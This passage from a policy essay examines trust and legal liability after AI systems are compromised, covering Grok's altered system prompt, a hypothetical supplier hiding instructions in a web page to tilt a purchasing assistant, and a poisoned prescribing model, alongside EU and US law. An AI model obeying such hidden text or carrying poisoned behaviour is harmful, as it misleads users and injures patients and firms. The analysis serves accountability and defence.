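| Attack on the first task, after which the person works alone | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Attack on the last task, with reliance until then | 2.8 | 1.9 |

When the person is the better judge, an early attack prevents errors because it makes her stop relying on the AI. When the AI is better, driving her away does more harm than misleading her once at the end. The attack no longer influences her through the AI's answers, but she keeps making mistakes that the AI would have avoided. So an attack that drives users away limits its own harm only if they have something at least as good to fall back on. If the attacker wanted people to abandon the system, driving them away achieves that goal.

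The argument also depends on users noticing the attack. In the model, an attacked answer gets a low score. If the user finds it convincing and scores it 0.9 instead, reliance rises from 0.80 to 0.82, and the attacker can strike again on the next task. The ratings in *When AI Persuades* suggest that a convincing wrong answer may well get a good score. The position paper partly concedes this, noting that people often accept suggestions on low-risk tasks without scrutiny, which lets attackers strike more often. Self-limitation would have applied when Grok brought up South Africa in answer to questions about baseball, but it offers little protection against the supplier's hidden text.

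### Apologies, explanations and notices

The best response to a loss of trust may depend on whether people suspect incompetence or dishonesty. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apologies with denials after accusations of each kind. Apologies restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and denials restored more when it concerned honesty. A likely reason is that competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one lapse is weak evidence of incompetence, while a single dishonest act seems to reveal a person's character, and an apology confirms that the act happened. But when evidence of guilt came out later, people who had apologised were trusted more than people who had denied the accusation.

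xAI's statements fit this pattern, whatever the company intended. In July it apologised for a technical failure. In May it denied the charge of dishonesty by attributing the change to an employee who had broken its rules. That explanation was harder to accept after February, because a company whose staff keep rewriting the prompt without permission has a problem with its controls even if every word of its denial is true.

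Kim and colleagues measured which response regains trust, not whether the company deserves it, so a dishonest company could read their study as advice to deny everything. A company attacked by an outsider should normally both show that it didn't order the change and apologise for failing to prevent it. In the packaging supplier case, the assistant's maker would publish the hidden text, explain why the model followed it and admit that its filters missed it.

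An apology from the AI system itself is worth very little. In May, Grok apologised to users while the altered prompt was still in place, and it often brought up South Africa again in its next answer. In July it told a user that "MechaHitler was a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated", which could reassure only someone who already believed Grok. After a compromise, the notice should come from people at the company, through a channel the intruder couldn't have altered.

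Explanations and warnings can increase trust, but the increase isn't always justified. Ebinger and colleagues cite earlier driving studies in which people trusted automation more once they understood why it had failed. Warnings also increased trust in the *Are You Sure?* study. Both effects could mislead people after a compromise, since a clear account of the cause doesn't prove that anyone has fixed it. A company should therefore judge a notice by how many recipients recheck the affected answers rather than by how reassured they feel.

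People who relied on a compromised system need details about what happened. xAI's July statement gave the time of the update, the number of hours it was live and the wording of the faulty instructions, which is more than most companies offer. Amazon named its altered release, but McKinsey didn't say whether Lilli's instructions were intact. A useful notice would tell each person which answers they received while the system was compromised, what subjects the change concerned and whom to ask. If the company doesn't yet know the subjects or the period, it should say so without waiting, because people are acting on the answers in the meantime.

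### When distrust should spread

Losing trust in a system is the right response when it has become less trustworthy, or when nobody can yet tell whether it has. People who stopped asking Grok about politics on 14 May reacted sensibly, even before xAI explained anything. Their distrust should last until they have evidence that the system has been fixed, and should then fade faster for subjects the change did not affect.

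Deciding how far distrust should extend is harder. In the ransomware study, some drivers wrongly believed that the screen failures had affected the automated driving, but most let the car keep driving. Payre and colleagues conclude that people see a car's connections and its automation as separate. In the car itself they aren't always separate, because an intruder can sometimes use one part to reach another.

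When one system is compromised, people should also lose trust in any other system that shares the part that failed. If an employee can rewrite one assistant's prompt without review, other assistants whose prompts go through the same process are equally exposed, even if they have given perfect answers so far. The same is true of products built on the same poisoned model and tools that load their instructions from the same database. Customers usually can't see these connections, so the supplier, which can, should list the affected products and those it has checked and found sound.

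By contrast, an unauthorised edit at xAI is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a hospital's software for reading scans. Golbeck and the investor Paul Graham both rightly concluded from the Grok incident that the people who control any popular chatbot could change what it tells the public. But a doctor who stopped using a sound diagnostic tool because of the news about Grok would be in the right-hand column of the table above, making mistakes that the tool would have caught.

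## Who answers to customers and employees in law

People who acted on altered answers may have lost money or damaged their health, and they may need compensation as well as an explanation from the company. Whether they can get it depends on what they lost, whom they can identify as responsible and what they can prove. There seems to be no published judgment yet on a claim by someone misled by a compromised AI system, so the closest guide is a Canadian case about an ordinary mistake.

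### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars to a passenger who had received wrong information from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but didn't get the reduction. Of the award, 650.88 dollars was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

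Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood the airline to be saying that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

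The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the answer was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the answer was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Moffatt didn't have to show why the chatbot made the mistake. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, but Rivers still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

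A customer misled by a compromised chatbot could use the same argument without knowing about the attack. But the company would have a better defence than Air Canada had, because it could show that it had restricted access to the system prompt, reviewed changes and tested the answers, and that an intruder got in anyway. The ruling does not establish how much care is enough against an attacker.

Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the correct rule was on the airline's site. Few customers take screenshots, and there is no official correct answer to check a supplier recommendation against.

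The ruling carries little legal weight. The tribunal isn't a court (Business Law Today) and hears small claims of up to 5,000 dollars (Mondaq, *It was my chatbot not me*). Rivers decided the case on documents alone. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline never submitted the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might have won. Sookman's (2024) commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development because earlier cases had dealt with liability for pre-programmed automated tools.

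### The AI Act and high-risk systems

The European Union has three laws that bear on compromised AI, and most of their rules have yet to take effect.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 26, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
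| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 26, for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's strictest rules cover systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 doesn't mention system prompts or stored memories, but an attack through either would alter a system's outputs and so fall under the general rule.

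Developers also have to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This protects people against weak systems more than against poisoned ones, because a poisoned medical model can score as well as a clean one, and its declared accuracy would then be correct. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines why these requirements may be hard to implement, drawing on machine-learning research. Much will depend on the technical standards and measurement methods that the paper is meant to inform.

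Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. This duty covers systems to which workers will be subject, such as software that assesses their performance, and doesn't require employers to tell staff about an attack. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, but this duty doesn't extend to telling the workers who used the system. The AI Act allows national laws that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

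Job applicants have slightly more legal protection. In David C's example of a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV, the recruitment system would be high-risk, and a rejected rival could ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, a right the Austrian regulator RTR describes in *Deployer obligations*. But an employer that hadn't noticed the hidden instruction would explain in good faith that the other candidate scored higher.

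Articles 15 and 26 were due to apply to recruitment software from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them in an amending law known as the Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, medical devices are among the regulated products with the later date of August 2028. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements for some of these products where other EU law already gives equal protection.

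A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a system in July 2028 and use it for years without the protection of Article 15.

The purchasing officer's AI assistant compares packaging suppliers, which isn't a high-risk use. The amended act still requires her employer to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the employer doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

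### Software as a defective product

The AI Act sets rules for how companies build and use AI systems, and authorities can fine them for violations. When the EU's AI Office imposes a fine, the money goes to the Union's budget. Injured people have to seek compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product. Recital 13, part of the directive's introduction, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service.

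In May 2026 the EU corrected the new directive's start date, so that it applies to products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026" instead of "after 9 December 2026". The old directive, from 1985, continues only for products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still has the original wording.

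A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, so a security flaw can be a defect. If an attacker exploits the flaw, the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract.

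The directive covers individuals only, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It covers financial loss that results from one of these kinds of damage, such as an injured person's lost wages, but not financial loss on its own. Moffatt's loss was money paid for air tickets, so a European passenger in the same position would get nothing under the directive and would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

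### Reporting an attack

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the one on an incident within a month.

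These reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains. This duty to inform users is the most useful part of the law for people who may have acted on altered answers.

An incident can be severe even if no data leaks. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, it qualifies if it could damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions, or could introduce malicious code. One example is an attacker compromising a manufacturer's channel for security updates. The tampered release of Amazon's coding assistant in 2025 was very similar. Amazon would have had to report it to affected users as well as the authorities, even though a syntax error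 stopped the code from running properly.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act has large gaps for AI. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that software used only remotely through a browser isn't a "product with digital elements", the category the act covers. An installed app is, and so is the remote processing it needs to work if the app's manufacturer is responsible for that processing. Two employees could therefore receive the same altered answer from the same assistant, but only the one using the app would be using a product the act covers. Medical devices are exempt because other laws regulate them. The act also wouldn't cover an internal assistant that isn't sold, like McKinsey's Lilli. Data-protection law requires companies to report breaches of personal data, but a system prompt rarely contains any.

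The reporting system is basic so far. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a web form in English, with no way for a company's software to submit reports automatically. The platform will accept voluntary reports of near misses later. Many attempted manipulations of AI would count as near misses, including failed ones that might warn other companies.

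### A patient and a poisoned prescribing system

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. In January 2027, a company launches an AI system that advises hospital doctors on prescriptions. Somebody has poisoned its training text, so it sometimes recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. In March, a doctor follows this advice, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage.

She can claim against the company that made the system, because she is an individual with a physical injury and the product went on sale after 8 December 2026. If the company built on another firm's model and the poison was in that model, she can also claim against that firm as the maker of a defective component. If either is outside the EU, she can claim against its importer or authorised representative. Neither the unknown attacker's wrongdoing nor any carelessness by the doctor reduces these claims.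 Her claim against the hospital would fall under national rules on medical negligence.

She has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone poisoned the model. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical difficulties still make her case excessively hard to prove after disclosure, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Her expert might test the same version of the system on similar patient cases and find that it keeps recommending the same combination.

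One of the company's two serious defences is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while it controlled the product. Poisoned models pass standard benchmarks, which would help the company's case. But researchers have published these attacks, and a pharmacist's questions about dangerous drug combinations would probably have revealed this one. The defence is much stronger for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Member states may abolish this defence, so the claimant's chances could depend on where she lives.

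The company could also argue that it supplied information, which recital 13 excludes from the meaning of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a wrong health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient would answer that her complaint is about the software, which produced dangerous advice specifically for her. Courts haven't settled the point, but she has the better argument, since the new directive expressly includes software and would otherwise do little for users of advisory systems.

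Postponing the AI Act weakens her position somewhat. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Article 15 might be such a rule, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then she would have to rely on the security requirements in existing medical-device law. If the company had launched the system in November 2026, she also couldn't use the new rules on evidence and would have to argue that the 1985 directive covered software.

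### A firm and a tilted recommendation

The purchasing officer's firm is in a much weaker position. Suppose the contract she signed costs 200,000 euros more than the best rival offer. The firm can't recover that money under the Product Liability Directive, however badly the assistant's maker protected its product, because the firm isn't an individual and has lost only money.

The firm could sue the maker for breach of contract. Business software contracts often limit liability to the fees paid over a year. If the firm pays 30 euros a month for each of 50 users, such a limit would be 18,000 euros, and the firm would still bear 182,000 euros of the loss even if it won. The firm would also have to show that the maker had promised more than it delivered, which is hard if the maker had warned that it couldn't stop every prompt injection.

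The supplier that hid the text is the better target for a lawsuit, because the firm knows who it is. National laws on fraud or misrepresentation might apply, but the supplier addressed its hidden instruction to a machine and may never have told the purchasing officer anything false. A court could reasonably decide that deceiving the officer through her AI assistant still counts as deceiving her, but the firm would have to pay for litigation to find out.

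Manipulation through hidden text on a supplier's page is easier to prove than model poisoning, provided someone saved the page. An expert could run the same comparison 20 times with the hidden text and 20 times without it. If the supplier came first 19 times with the text and six times without, it would struggle to argue that it won by chance. If the supplier has deleted the text and nobody kept a copy, the firm probably has no case.

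| Possible defendant | Injured patient | Firm that overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the AI system | Product liability | Contract, often with a low limit |
| Maker of the underlying model | Product liability, if the model was defective | Usually no contract with it |
| Organisation that used the system | National negligence law | None, because the firm used it itself |
| Person who altered the answer | National law, if anyone finds the attacker | National law on fraud or misrepresentation |

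The purchasing officer may lose a bonus or her job, and none of the three EU laws compensates her for that. National employment law often limits how much an employer can recover from an employee for an honest mistake, and evidence of the hidden text would help her in a dispute. The two suppliers that lost the contract were harmed too. They might have a claim under rules on misleading advertising, which protect competitors as well as customers, but they would first have to learn why they lost.

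In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault in some of these claims under national law, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Security promises in the United States

American consumer law takes another approach by holding companies to what they say about security. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can therefore act against a false promise of security without tracing anyone's loss to a particular attack.

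In January 2025 the FTC accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers, many of them small businesses, by claiming that it used reasonable security. Intruders had broken into its hosting service several times since 2019, and in one case visitors to some customers' websites ended up on malicious sites. The settlement, final since May 2025, prohibits false claims about security and requires a security programme with regular outside assessments, but it provides no compensation for customers.

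The case wasn't about AI, but its reasoning would apply to a company that advertises an assistant as safe from manipulation while knowing that it isn't. It could even help a business like the purchasing officer's, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out. But cautious companies can avoid making such promises. OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved was useful to customers, but it would also make a deception charge harder to prove. The FTC can still call poor security unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, although many states have consumer laws that allow private claims.

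### Whether liability makes systems safer

Supporters of liability argue that companies will protect people better if they have to pay for the harm. Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because the company knows its own system and can choose the cheapest effective protection. It also gives a maker a reason not to sell a language model for work where a successful attack would be very costly. Schneier's argument for law over trust depends on such penalties.

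The objection is that hidden manipulation is hard to prove, and that companies will take little account of harm they are unlikely to pay for. A company's expected bill is roughly

d × w × H

where H is the harm, d is the chance that victims discover it, and w is the chance that those who discover it win. Take harm of one million euros, a one in ten chance of discovery and an even chance of winning. The company should expect to pay 50,000 euros, so a protection that costs 200,000 and would prevent all the harm looks like a waste of money.

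The Product Liability Directive mostly raises w, the chance that a victim who sues will win. If disclosure and presumptions increased it from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected bill would rise to 90,000 euros. Even if every victim who sued won, the bill would not exceed 100,000 euros, because nine victims in ten would never sue. Economists such as Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have proposed multiplying damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability, which here would mean paying victims 20 times their loss if w stayed at 50 per cent. The directive compensates only actual losses, and a multiplier that large would be hard to justify against a company that was itself the victim of an attacker.

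So the objection holds for manipulation that nobody discovers, but it doesn't justify giving up on liability. A patient with damaged kidneys knows that something went wrong, and her doctors have a reason to look for the cause, so liability should work fairly well for her. It will do little about thousands of slightly worse purchases, which no buyer would think to investigate. Outside testing and duties to notify users are more useful in those cases because they raise the chance of discovery.

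Liability can also discourage companies from keeping evidence. A court can order a company to disclose only the records it still has, so one that deletes its logs early has less to hand over. The AI Act limits this for high-risk systems by requiring organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The logs could be gone before she suspects the AI system. Lawmakers could require longer storage for systems that can injure people, though this would add to the risk to privacy.
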